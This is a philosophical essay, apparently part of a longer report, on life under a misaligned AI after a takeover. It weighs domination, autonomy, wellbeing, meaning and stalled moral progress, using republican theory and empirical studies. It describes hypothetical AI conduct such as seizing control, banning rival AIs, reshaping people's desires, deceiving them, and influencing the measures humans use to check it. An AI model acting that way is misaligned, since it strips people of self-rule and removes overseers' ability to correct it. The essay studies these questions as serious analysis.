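Philosophers in the republican tradition usually begin with slavery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group of slaves whose master may legally whip them whenever he likes but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, these slaves have a good deal of it, a conclusion republicans find absurd. *Freedom as non-domination* quotes the English writer Algernon Sidney, whose *Discourses Concerning Government* was published posthumously in 1698. Sidney held that a man who serves "the best and gentlest man in the world" is as much a slave as one who serves the worst.

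The philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to revive this idea. His *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) identifies freedom with not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other". *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) takes a fuller definition from Pettit's earlier work, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. In Pettit's image, an open door is not enough for freedom if a doorkeeper could easily close it.

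The definition does not depend on what the powerful party does. A slave who expects trouble if he displeases his master will work out what the master wants and do it, so the master controls him without having to act. Custody could work the same way. If people knew that the AI stopped anyone from building a rival, but not exactly which work it would stop, cautious parents might steer their children away from computer science altogether, and the AI would never need to intervene.

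Some interference is not domination. Hamilton repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who thanks you for locking up the drink. An alcoholic who asked for the lock can presumably ask for the key back. People living under an AI's control after a takeover might also welcome a ban on building another AI, but they could not repeal it if they changed their minds.

### Domination in the reserve and the managed population

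The AI has the power to interfere in both the self-governing reserve and the managed population. It uses that power far more in the managed population, but on Pettit's account the power alone makes people unfree. The reserve runs its own schools only because the AI allows it to, and the AI could close them tomorrow. The AI therefore dominates both groups equally. Most people would much rather live in the reserve, so domination must be only part of what is disturbing about the managed population.

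On the republican view, a state can enforce laws without dominating its citizens if they can contest its decisions and replace the people who make them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) asks whether humans could have this kind of control over a superintelligence. Its test case, which is much more favourable to humans than custody, is an AI that tries to do the job it was given, within a limited mandate that humans must regularly renew and can revoke.

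Rost compares this AI with a central bank. The bank knows more about money than the legislature does, but legislators can look at inflation, question the bank's officials and occasionally change its mandate. A superintelligence might understand these checks better than the people applying them, and it could influence the measures they use to judge it. A central bank can be easy to correct even when it is hard to understand, but the checks on a superintelligence would tend to fail together because they all rely on people's ability to judge its work.

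Republicans normally respond to domination by reforming the institution responsible. Rost argues that this remedy "loses its target" when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself. Nobody yet has a good account of what it would mean to contest such a ruler's decisions, and people in custody would not have even a formal right to contest them.

People can sometimes escape domination by leaving. A worker can quit a bullying employer and a citizen can emigrate, which gives employers and governments some reason to treat them well. The people of the reserve cannot leave Earth, and the AI rules everywhere they might go. In the managed population, probably nobody would want to leave, because the AI shapes what people want.

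Domination comes in degrees, and Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mentions two situations in which humans might face less of it. If several AIs shared power and some cared about people, they might set up institutions that limited what any AI could do to humans. Humans might also keep weapons so destructive, and so hard to destroy in a first strike, that seizing the Earth would not be worth the risk of retaliation. In this second situation, humans would have no say over the rest of the galaxy, but they would not live at the AI's mercy on Earth. This would hardly count as custody, since the AI would not hold effectively all power over their future.

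### Whether an AI can dominate anyone

The republican objection to AI control, that the AI would dominate people, fails if an AI is more like a storm than a master. A storm can ruin a farmer without dominating him, because it has no will.

*Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) argues that governments can reduce domination by replacing officials' discretion with automated systems. As Hamilton reports the argument, algorithms cannot be dominating agents because they have no will or intentions, and their decisions don't vary with mood, hunger or pride. Sparks and Jayaram accept that citizens must still be able to challenge the results, because otherwise a system might carry out the will of whoever built it. Their argument suits software that applies fixed rules. But a superintelligence that had taken over the world would pursue aims, make plans and revise them in response to what people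 did. Whether or not it was conscious, that seems enough of a will for people to be subject to it.

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov compares living under a superintelligence to living under the laws of physics, which people obey in every detail without being coerced. A superintelligence could similarly arrange the world so that weaker minds still made their own decisions, and it might even aim not to coerce them. This is a good reason to think that people in the reserve could make real choices. But they would not be free in Pettit's sense, because nobody can change the laws of physics at will, whereas the AI could tighten its rules at any time if it disliked what people were building.

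The comparison would be closer if the AI irrevocably bound itself to leave the reserve alone. People would then face a fixed limit on what they could do, which the AI could not change at will. But it is hard to see how such a powerful agent could make itself unable to change its mind, or how people could check that it had.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that an AI that could interfere with people but never wanted to would still be their master. He also wonders whether an AI that was incapable of certain desires would be an agent at all. Luck (2024), who examines Sparrow's argument in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet we are still agents. A reliably gentle AI could therefore be an agent, and so presumably it could dominate people.

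Nesov expects that if humanity survives, it will live under superintelligent government whether or not an AI takes over. If he is right, part of the republican complaint applies to good futures too, so it counts less against custody in particular.

### Autonomy, self-rule and dignity

Autonomy is the ability to run one's own life. *Algorithms and Autonomy* distinguishes having this ability from using it, succeeding at it and having a right to it. A composer in the reserve could have the ability, use it and succeed. She chooses her work, friends and religion, and nobody secretly steers her. But she has no enforceable right to any of this, because the AI could take it away. A woman who wanted to be an astronaut would be worse off, because the AI rules out that life.

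People in the managed population seem to make choices, but the AI has shaped what they want. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes a kind of domination in which one party controls a person's information or circumstances so thoroughly that she always chooses what that party wants her to, whatever her own values. The AI can also shape her values, so that she most wants what it has chosen for her.

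Parents, schools and advertisers also shape what people want, so outside influence cannot be the whole problem. But people usually grow up among competing influences, and many later reject some of what their parents taught them. In the managed population, the AI alone plans what people will want, and they have no competing influence to turn to. Autonomy therefore explains the preference for the reserve in a way that non-domination does not.

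A community can lack collective self-rule even if all its members run their own lives. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing better entitles someone to give orders. A superintelligence that governed brilliantly would still need some other claim to govern. One possibility comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argues that an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People can judge whether it does so from its record, without understanding its reasoning. Rost considers this the most promising defence of AI government but doubts that people could check the record of something so much more capable than themselves.

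The reserve largely governs itself in local matters, and is free to pass bad laws, but it has no say on the largest questions. Bales calls this disenfranchisement and describes a very similar case, in which humans control most of the Earth's resources while AIs use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own civilisation. He is unsure whether this should count as disempowerment, since humanity could still flourish. Having no say over distant places is not always an injury; nobody thinks Icelanders are oppressed because they can't vote in Brazil. The people of the reserve have a stronger complaint about the ban on leaving, because it restricts what they themselves may do.

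Bales distinguishes between mild and radical disempowerment of humanity, though he does not draw a precise line. He notes that AIs might be able to make humanity harmless by restricting only a few dangerous technologies, as governments do now. People could then still build good lives for themselves. The reserve fits this description, so its people would be only mildly disempowered in daily life but radically disempowered over the future of civilisation. Bales thinks AIs would be more likely to severely restrict daily life if their goals covered vast stretches of space and time, because even slight human interference might then seem worth preventing.

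An AI could violate people's dignity without taking away either kind of self-government. Immanuel Kant held that a person has dignity and, unlike a thing with a price, cannot be replaced by something of equal value. He also held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. An AI that preserved humans as curiosities, or to convince aliens that it could be trusted, would be treating them merely as means, even if it treated them gently. People in its custody would still have their full dignity, because dignity in Kant's sense does not depend on how others behave. The wrong would be the AI's failure to respect it.

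Other philosophers understand dignity as a status, which people can lose. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes republican freedom as being able to look others in the eye, without fear or deference. Pettit uses this as an "eyeball test" of whether people live as equals. People in the reserve could pass it with one another but not with the AI. Luck points out that nobody could pass it with God either. Many religious people don't find that degrading, although they also trust that God is good.

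### If most people are powerless already

Someone might object that nearly everyone already lives at the discretion of others. An ordinary worker has no control over the economy that could take away her job, or over which technologies companies develop. She has little idea why her phone shows her one video rather than another. In an evenly divided electorate of 100 million, her vote has about a 1 in 12,500 chance of deciding the result, and practically none if one side is clearly ahead. For most of history, most people had no vote at all, yet many of them still found plenty of meaning in their families, friends and work. If bankers and officials she will never meet already decide so much of her life, she may not care much whether AIs replace them.

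This argument is persuasive about individuals, but much less so about humanity as a whole. Individual voters have almost no power, but together they can remove a government. Even a dictator needs people to grow food, pay taxes and fight for him, and regimes have fallen when soldiers refused to fire on crowds. An AI with its own factories and robots would not depend on people in any of these ways.

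Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AIs are strong enough to overpower humans but still need their labour or fear their resistance. AIs in this zone have a motive to control people, but people have something to bargain with. A much stronger AI might leave humans alone because it had nothing to gain or fear from them. Humans would face less interference but be more completely at its mercy.

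The objection does show that we should compare custody with the freedom people have, or could realistically expect, rather than with an ideal republic. Someone who now lives in fear of a violent husband or a corrupt police force might be more independent in the reserve if the AI kept human bullies in check. She would then have one remote master instead of several nearby ones. Her feelings about that would matter to her wellbeing, but a republican would say that she was still not free.

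### Can an unfree life be worse than none?

Extinction leaves nobody free, so the loss of freedom cannot by itself make life under an AI's control worse than extinction. That life would be worse only if the bad in it outweighed the good.

If freedom is one good among several, we can estimate how much it matters to someone by asking how many years of life she would give up to live the rest free, much as health economists measure the burden of an illness. If 30 free years are as good to her as 40 years in the reserve, a year in the reserve is worth 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 of a free year. A year there would be worth less than nothing only if she would rather die at once than live through it.

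This discount makes little difference on the proportional view, where the reserve's score falls from 10⁻¹⁶ to 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. It matters more if we count only people who are already alive. A takeover that killed 35% of them and let the rest live for 1,400 years scored 0.65 when a year in custody counted as much as a free one, and it scores 0.49 with the discount.

Luck also weighs freedom against other goods, arguing that we should want to be optimally rather than maximally free. Luck imagines a decadent future humanity that tries to destroy or dominate every alien civilisation, and an AI that stops it. The future with the AI seems better, even though the AI dominates people. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy. These examples offer little support for custody,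 because they depend on a ruler that interferes for the right reasons, and nobody could count on a misaligned AI to do that. Children also eventually grow up and leave their parents' control.

Other people would refuse to trade any freedom for comfort or a longer life. The Stanford Encyclopedia's older entry reports that republicans from ancient Rome to eighteenth-century America considered freedom the supreme political value. If freedom has strict priority, custody is better than extinction when we measure the freedom people enjoy, because people in the reserve have autonomy and some local self-rule. But extinction is better if we measure the domination people suffer, because no one would be left to dominate.

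But if we only wanted to minimise domination, painless extinction would also be better than today's world, and surely very few republicans believe that. The encyclopedia describes domination as the great evil to avoid "in organising a community and a polity". That is a principle for people who already live together, and it does not imply that it would be better if nobody lived at all.

Some people have said that they would rather die than live in subjection. In 1775 the American revolutionary Patrick Henry reportedly demanded liberty or death while urging Virginia to prepare for war. He was proposing to risk death for a chance of liberty, which is different from preferring certain death to British rule. On a scale where death is 0 and a free life is 1, someone who prefers an even chance of freedom or death to certain subjection must value subjection at less than 0.5, but she could still value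 it above 0 and so prefer it to death.

The Roman senator Cato the Younger had no such chance left when he killed himself in 46 BC, after Caesar's victory in North Africa, rather than accept a pardon. In Plutarch's account, he objects that Caesar has no right to spare people as if he were their master. An AI that spared humanity would also be acting as a master. Cato evidently thought living by another man's mercy was worse than death, and we shouldn't assume he was mistaken about his own life.

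But Cato decided only for himself. Plutarch describes him helping others escape and discussing how to win mercy for those who stayed. Extinction would impose his choice on everyone, including children and people who would much rather live. In the reserve, each person could at least judge whether life under the AI was worth living, whereas in the managed population the AI could prevent anyone from coming to think as Cato did.

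## Whether provided-for but powerless people would live well

A composer living under an AI's control might be unfree and still love her life. Whether that life would be good for her depends on what makes any life go well. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe three main accounts. Hedonists hold that only the quality of her experiences matters. Preference theorists hold that her life goes well if she gets what she wants. On the objective-list view, things like knowledge, friendship and appreciating beauty also make her life better in themselves.

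People who disagree about these theories can usually agree on how to help someone today. Money, schooling and medicine tend to make people happier, get them more of what they want and widen what they can know and do. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this agreement to break down in a civilisation that can design minds. Such a civilisation might fill the future with "happiness machines", beings in permanent bliss who have no meaningful autonomy and never grow. On a hedonist view this future would be close to ideal, but on an objective-list view it might lack almost everything of value. An AI that shaped a human population would face a similar choice about the people in it.

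### Pleasure and the experience machine

If the AI kept trying to make people happier, a hedonist would probably come to prefer the managed population to the self-governing reserve. Self-governing people cause a good deal of their own misery through feuds, bad marriages and foolish laws, and an AI that shaped their culture and beliefs could prevent much of it.

In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom argues that people who sneer at a life of pure pleasure might change their minds if they could sample the pleasures that mature technology would make possible. He thinks pleasure might turn out to be the most important ingredient of a good future, though he would add others.

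The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that pleasure isn't enough. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank and believed it was all real. Most people say they wouldn't plug in. Nozick thought this was because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experiences, and because we want contact with a reality that nobody made for us.

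In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in an experience machine all along and could now leave it. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half chose to stay. When he told them that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, 87% did. Some of people's reluctance to enter the machine may therefore come from attachment to the life they already have. People born under an AI's control would have the same attachment to their own lives, so their wish to keep them would be weak evidence of how good those lives were.

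Nozick's objection to the experience machine has almost no force against the reserve and a fair amount against the managed population, though neither population lives in such a machine. If a woman in the reserve writes a novel, the book and its readers are real. In the managed population they are real too, but the AI may have arranged for the readers to like the book, and much of what the woman believes about her world may be false.

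### Desires that the AI has adjusted

On a preference theory, most people in the reserve would live well, but a few would live badly. A woman who longs to be an astronaut, for example, could never become one. Someone who wishes that humanity would settle the galaxies may lose less, because preference theorists usually count only desires about a person's own life. If they counted every desire, a person's life would go better when a sick stranger she had once wished well recovered, even if she never heard of the stranger again.

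The managed population would do better still, because the AI could make sure people wanted only what they would get. Many people will see this as a problem with the theory. Parfit imagined offering someone an addictive drug that gives no pleasure, and a free lifetime supply of it. Every morning she would wake with an intense desire for the drug and immediately satisfy it. If wellbeing were simply the sum of satisfied desires, the addiction would greatly benefit her.

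Parfit's remedy was to consider what people want for their lives as a whole. The addict would rather not be an addict, so satisfying her cravings does not improve her life. This works less well for the managed population, because the AI can shape desires about whole lives as easily as cravings. A preference theorist could instead ask what people would want if they knew where their desires came from. That would rule out contentment that depends on ignorance. But a skilful AI might produce people who learned where their desires came from and were still content. The theorist would then have to accept that their lives were going well or object to them on other grounds.

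The case is simpler for people who were adults when the AI took over, because if the AI replaced their aims, their original aims would go unfulfilled.

An objective list theory gives the opposite ranking. The reserve's people can have deep friendships, learn a great deal and create beautiful things. People in the managed population could love one another sincerely, but they would have little autonomy and unreliable knowledge. Some philosophers combine the theories and hold that a life goes well when a person enjoys things that are worth enjoying. On that view, the managed population's pleasure from friendship or music still counts for something, but pleasure from a belief that the AI invented may count for very little.

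### When nothing needs doing

If an AI did everything better than people, their lives could be comfortable but pointless. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers what would give life meaning in a "post-instrumental" world, where no practical task requires human effort. He assumes that humans have developed superintelligence safely and use it well.

In the podcast, Bostrom compares practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton. People have always had to earn a living, cook and look after their health, and these demands give their lives shape. Hammerton (2024), who reviewed Bostrom's book, explains that the problem it describes goes well beyond the usual worry about losing jobs. Without paid work, people could still exercise and study, but in Bostrom's world tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept, and an AI could edit new knowledge straight into their brains.

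Bostrom's replies start with pleasure and rich experience, such as delight in beauty or in understanding a truth. He then adds artificial purpose. Golfers want to get a ball into 18 holes, but only by hitting it with a club, and people could set themselves any number of other goals that require their own effort. They could also have purposes that they hadn't simply made up. If your friend wants you to write the speech for her wedding yourself, no machine can do it for you. Similarly, a community that sent robots to perform its rituals would not have kept its traditions going.

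None of this requires control of the world. A father teaching his daughter to swim doesn't need a say in how anyone uses distant galaxies, and a choir loses nothing if an AI can sing better.

Some kinds of meaning might be harder to keep. Hammerton describes the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life has to produce something of value in the world. Bostrom answers that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but objects that Bostrom doesn't defend it against rival theories or explain how much pleasure would make up for missing meaning.

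Danaher and his fellow philosopher Sven Nyholm approach the problem through achievement. They hold that an achievement is greater when the result is more valuable, it owes less to luck, it takes more effort and the person freely chose to pursue it. Automation threatens the first three, because a person who only follows a machine's instructions contributes little. Their example of what people stand to lose is Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go, who lost four games out of five to the program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired in 2019, saying that he could no longer be the best even if he became the top human player.

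Lee's despair was sincere, but other people kept playing Go, and chess has flourished since computers overtook its champions. Danaher himself, in his book *Automation and Utopia*, recommends a future built largely around games. A composer in the reserve could still meet all four conditions for achievement. A doctor there could too, but her achievement would seem smaller if everyone knew the AI could cure her patients instantly. In the managed population, the AI might have chosen a person's ambition and arranged her success, which would take away most of her credit for it.

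Games might also become duller. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a weightlifter whose genes and training plan let a computer predict exactly how much he will lift in two years, which would leave little reason to watch him. Alexander prefers Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones without magical technology, where a climber who falls into a crevasse really dies. Humans in charge of their own future could argue about whether to allow such zones, and Alexander thinks that kind of politics might itself give people purpose. Under an AI's control, people could ask for these zones, but the AI would decide whether to allow them.

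People could find purpose more easily in the reserve than in Bostrom's utopia. If the AI prevented epidemics and wars but left people to teach, build and nurse one another, they would have plenty of useful work. Nesov suggests in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that a superintelligence looking after humans well would leave some of their problems unsolved so that they still had meaningful challenges. But this restraint could harm people. For example, patients would die if an AI withheld the cure for a fatal disease to give doctors a sense of purpose.

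Free humans with superintelligent helpers would face the same dilemma, so the loss of practical purpose is only a small part of the difference between custody and a good human-directed future. But free humans would have the advantage of deciding for themselves how much their helpers leave undone.

### Evidence about control

Many people have lived with everything provided and few decisions to make, though none under a superintelligence. Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin studied some of them in a Connecticut nursing home for *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). One group of residents heard a talk about their responsibility for themselves, made some choices and looked after a plant. The other group heard that the staff were responsible for them, and the staff watered their plants. The first group became more alert and active and had a greater sense of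 wellbeing.

According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, only 45 residents took part in the happiness measurements, and 51% of the sample did not respond. Average happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65 in the group with more responsibility and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 in the other group. The second measurement came only three weeks after the talks.

Langer and Rodin became famous for their follow-up 18 months later. In figures that the psychologist Christopher Green (2014) took from it, 7 of the 47 residents with more responsibility had died, compared with 13 of the 44 others. Langer and Rodin first reported a *z* of 3.14 for this difference, which would make it very unlikely to be due to chance. They later published a correction that cut *z* to about 1.74 (a *p*-value of about 0.08) and called the result "only marginally significant". The trade publication McKnight's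 reported in *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* that other scholars had cited the original 848 times and the correction six times.

Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, concludes that more responsibility had no true effect on deaths, which is also more than the data can support. The odds of dying were 2.4 times as high in the group with less responsibility, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated from Green's figures, runs from about 0.85 to 6.7. The study is therefore compatible with responsibility having a large benefit, no effect or a slight harm.

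Hall's criticism of the design is more serious. The researchers assigned whole floors, so kinder staff or better light on one floor could have produced the entire difference. The uncertainty is therefore wider than that interval. A later, similarly small study, *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, found that residents with more choice and responsibility gained self-esteem and felt more competent.

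In another nursing-home experiment, in the 1970s, the psychologist Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit residents. Residents who could decide when the visits happened, or who at least knew when to expect them, did better than those whose visitors turned up at random. After the visits ended, the residents who had gained most declined sharply, while the others stayed much as they were. The groups were again tiny, but if the pattern is real, an AI that gave people control and later took it back could leave them worse off than if it had never given them any.

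The second Whitehall study recruited 10,308 British civil servants aged 35 to 55 in London offices, starting in 1985. Over about five years, the odds of developing heart disease were nearly twice as high for people who had little control over their work at two measurements as for those with consistently high control. Low control also accounted for much of the difference in heart disease between senior and junior grades.

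This was an observational study, and junior staff differed from senior staff in many ways that began in childhood. A 2012 analysis pooled data on almost 200,000 European workers and found that people in demanding jobs with little control had a 23% higher risk of heart disease, which is a real but modest effect. An AI with excellent medicine could presumably prevent the heart disease, leaving only whatever distress people felt.

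### Evidence about work and income

The people of Marienthal, an Austrian village, lost nearly all their work when its textile mill closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the villagers and found that the unemployed, especially the men, lost their sense of time and did less with their free hours than when they had jobs. Library loans fell by about half, even though borrowing had become free. The researchers described most families as resigned.

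Marienthal is an imperfect preview of custody because its people were desperately poor. Among the families the researchers studied closely, those still in good spirits had about 34 schillings a month for each adult or the equivalent in children, while the apathetic ones had about 19. The researchers had no comparable village with money but no work, so they could not separate the effects of idleness from those of hunger.

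An experiment in a Rohingya refugee camp in Bangladesh, published in 2022, comes much closer to separating them. Researchers randomly offered some refugees a simple record-keeping job and gave others about the same amount of money without work. The job improved psychological wellbeing, but the money alone did not. Two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue without pay. The refugees could not leave or legally take ordinary jobs, so they were in some ways closer to custody than any other group here, though in far worse material conditions.

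Guaranteed-income trials test how being provided for affects people who are otherwise free. In 2017 and 2018 Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month without conditions, roughly what they would have received in basic unemployment benefit. In a later survey, recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10 on average, against 6.8 for people on the ordinary system. Because the amounts were similar, the difference may have come from dealing with less bureaucracy and being able to earn without losing the payment. It may also reflect who answered the survey, since only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group responded.

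In a larger American trial, the research organisation OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The people who received $1,000 worked slightly less and had more leisure. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but these gains had disappeared by the second. Money from a distant provider evidently didn't harm them psychologically, but it didn't transform their lives either.

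### What carries over to custody

All these people lacked control over ordinary things, such as when visitors came or how to organise a day's work. People in the reserve would have that control, but they would have no say in the future of civilisation. Hardly anyone has such a say now, and no experiment has measured how losing it collectively affects people. The evidence therefore gives more reason to worry about an AI that runs people's daily lives than about one that keeps them on Earth.

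The nursing home study gives a hedonist less reason to worry about the managed population than one might expect. A talk about responsibility and a plant to care for may have been enough to lift residents' spirits. An AI could presumably make people feel in charge without letting them decide anything that mattered. They would then get the psychological benefit of control, and their lives would lack something only according to other theories of wellbeing.

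A superintelligence could also do things that no nursing home or welfare office can, such as curing depression and heart disease and finding each person work that is challenging but manageable. Status would be harder to provide because not everyone can be above average. But people could have many more fields to excel in, and they might mind the AI's superiority less than a manager's, just as few people envy a calculator's skill at arithmetic. The refugees valued even simple work, although this may have been partly because researchers really wanted the results. An AI that needed nothing from people could give them that sense of being useful only by having them help one another or by deceiving them.

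Surveys of life satisfaction allow a rough estimate of how good lives in the reserve would be. People in rich countries typically rate their lives at about 7 out of 10, and unemployment lowers the figure by up to about a point even after allowing for lost income. Small British surveys have put the level at which life is no better than being dead at around 1 or 2. If it is 2, a life rated 7 is 5 points above neutral, and a life with the full penalty for unemployment is worth

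(6 − 2) ÷ (7 − 2) = 0.8

of an ordinary free life, year for year.

| Life in the reserve | Rating | Value of a year, relative to a free year now |
|---|---|---|
| Powerlessness costs twice as much as unemployment | 5 | 0.6 |
| Powerlessness costs as much as unemployment | 6 | 0.8 |
| People live about as well as they do now | 7 | 1 |
| The AI's medicine and well-chosen challenges outweigh any loss | 9 | 1.4 |

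The calculation assumes that each point on the scale is equally valuable, which nobody has established. It also cannot apply to the managed population, because the AI would decide what those people told a survey. Still, any value from 0.6 to 1.4 seems reasonable for the reserve, and powerlessness would have to hurt five times as much as unemployment to bring the average life down to neutral.

Some individuals could fall that far. A scientist whose life's work the AI had banned might be inconsolable despite being healthy and well fed, and so might a parent who could not bear to raise children under a ruler they could never remove. Such people would probably be more common in the first generation than in the tenth.

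A comfortable population would, as a whole, have lives not worth living only if something bad enough outweighed the comfort. On a hedonist view, lasting boredom could do so, but an AI that cared how people felt could easily relieve it. If the AI sedated everyone, a hedonist would put their lives near zero, not below it. The hardest case is a managed population that is happy but thoroughly deceived. Lacking autonomy and knowledge can make such a life far poorer than it might have been. An objective-list theorist would judge it worse than no life at all only if they also counted deception or manipulation as an evil great enough to outweigh decades of happiness and affection, which is possible but hard to believe.

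## What is lost if human science, growth and moral progress stop

People under an AI's control could be happy but make no progress. After a billion pleasant years, people in the self-governing reserve might have the same understanding of physics, the same bodies and the same moral beliefs as on the first day. We can separate this loss from the loss of the stars by comparing two reserves with the same population on the same planet, one where the AI lets people go on learning and changing and one where it stops them.

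Bostrom expects that future lives on Earth could be considerably better than the average life today, because progress could partly overcome disease, poverty, injustice and the limits of human biology. An AI could deal with disease and poverty by itself. If the remaining improvements stop, the reserve loses half its value if they would have made each life twice as good, and 90% if they would have made each life ten times as good. On the proportional view this hardly matters, because even a 90% loss only lowers the reserve's score from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹⁷. For someone who cares mainly about how life on Earth goes, it could be the largest loss that people in custody suffer.

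### Stagnation beside a mature AI

Bostrom describes three forms of permanent stagnation. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, collapse and rebuild repeatedly, or reach a plateau perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below technological maturity. Custody looks most like the plateau. Bostrom thinks that the longer a plateau lasts, the more likely civilisation is to break out of it, upwards or downwards, so a permanent plateau would need something to maintain it. His example is a global regime that uses constant surveillance and manipulates people's brain chemistry. A ruling AI could also maintain a plateau, probably more easily.

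The classification assumes that nobody on the plateau has mature technology, but in custody the AI has it. Bostrom counts a civilisation as mature if it could quickly develop the relevant technologies, even if it never uses them, and he says a powerful enough civilisation of superintelligent machines would qualify. The people in the reserve would not qualify, even if they took the AI's medicines, because they could not make the medicines themselves. So custody can count as stagnation for humans but as flawed realization for intelligent life from Earth.

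Whether custody is labeled stagnation or flawed realization affects what has to be proved. Bostrom defines stagnation in purely descriptive terms, so if custody is stagnation, it is an existential catastrophe by definition, however well everyone lives. If it is flawed realization, someone must first show that most of the possible value is missing. Neither label fits well, because calling custody stagnation leaves out everything the AI builds, and calling it flawed realization could leave out what happens to human abilities if the total value is high enough.

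### Discovery

In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) develops a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who thought it would be a shame if the human story ended with its long endeavours incomplete. Knutzen's main example is science, which people can get closer to finishing because it has a goal, a systematic understanding of nature. He thinks art has no such goal, so people can value continuing it but can't complete it.

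Knutzen argues that scientific progress matters for more than the welfare it brings. He thinks it would be meaningful for people to find a unified theory of all physical forces even if the theory made nobody better off. He admits that this may sound like arranging a chain of lights in a pattern that no one will ever see, but replies that science, unlike the lights, aims at something worth having.

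An AI could give people the unified theory as soon as it took control. They would then have the understanding without having achieved it, and Knutzen values both. He compares science to a relay race that lasts for many lifetimes, in which every runner shares in the win. If a helicopter snatched the baton and flew it over the finish line, the runners would have little to celebrate. Humans would arguably share in the AI's success because they built it, but this would be less of a consolation if it had taken over the research against their will.

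Most people already get their scientific knowledge from others. Nearly everyone who understands the structure of DNA was taught it, and the knowledge is no less valuable for that. If human science stopped, people would lose the work of discovery, which few of them do, and the pride that others take in it. Free humans with superintelligent helpers would lose much of this too, unless they told the helpers not to share their discoveries.

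The loss is also limited, because a project with a goal can end even if people stay free. Knutzen imagines humanity running out of significant cultural developments a million years from now. If free people then remained on Earth until a billion years had passed, they would have nothing important left to find for 99.9% of that billion years.

In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* (2025), a reply to Knutzen, Masny asks what follows if a meaningful history is like a meaningful life. He starts from the philosopher Susan Wolf's view that a life gets its meaning from active engagement in worthwhile projects. On this view, being given the answers to physics would add no meaning, because nobody would have done anything. But Masny points out that art and moral effort count as well as science, and that they have no end point, since people can go on making art after they complete a particular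 work, such as a cathedral. The reserve could continue such projects, and start new ones, for as long as it lasted. Masny also mentions that it may matter only that there is enough meaning, not that there is as much as possible. If so, the end of human science would be a real loss but probably a modest one.

### Changing human nature

Bostrom claims that permanently preventing any transformation of human biology may itself be an existential catastrophe. He sees no reason to think that what we should value is the species *Homo sapiens* as biologists define it. Leaving the species behind might be very desirable, depending on what people became. Ord, quoted by Knutzen, finds it hard to believe that one species of ape could already be near the best possible quality of life after a few thousand years of civilisation.

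Moorhouse and MacAskill use an example from Dostoevsky to illustrate how much better experiences might become. He wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. They doubt he would really have made the trade, but he had an ordinary human brain, and nobody knows what larger or more complex minds could feel.

Many people would not want such transformations. Bostrom acknowledges that their value is disputed and cites Francis Fukuyama and Leon Kass, who have both warned against remaking human nature. If they are right, a ban protects something precious, but a ban that no one can lift also stops people from acting on better arguments they might later find.

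The ban on rivals would rule out large gains in intelligence. But the AI would have much less reason to forbid deeper empathy or a richer experience of music, so people in the reserve might be able to change themselves a good deal. People in the managed population could change even more, but the AI would choose how. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people might one day engineer themselves to be satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances", and an AI could make the same change to people.

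### Moral mistakes that nobody has noticed

Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our society is probably committing some terrible wrong without knowing it. He uses "moral catastrophe" to mean serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people are responsible, such as slavery.

His first argument is from history. Almost every past society oppressed people because of sex, race or birth, fought needless wars or tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible thought they were doing right. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams's parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. It would be a remarkable coincidence if his generation were the first to have no moral blind spots.

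His second argument is from the number of ways to go wrong. Suppose someone is 95% sure that each of 15 independent practices, such as the way her society treats prisoners, is not a catastrophe. Her confidence that all 15 are acceptable should be

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46,

so she should think it more likely than not that at least one is catastrophic. The calculation depends heavily on independence. If all 15 beliefs came from a single way of thinking that was either sound or unsound, the chance of any error could stay near 5%. The historical argument does not have this weakness, though both assume that there are moral truths to be wrong about.

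Williams doubts that people can protect themselves by being cautious about everything, because a country might be fighting too many foreign wars or too few, and punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently. He concludes that the best general protection is to keep learning and stay able to change. An AI that stopped people from learning and changing would remove that protection.

Asking people what future they wanted before fixing it forever would not guarantee a good one. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that grants humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they could choose a dismally flawed future.

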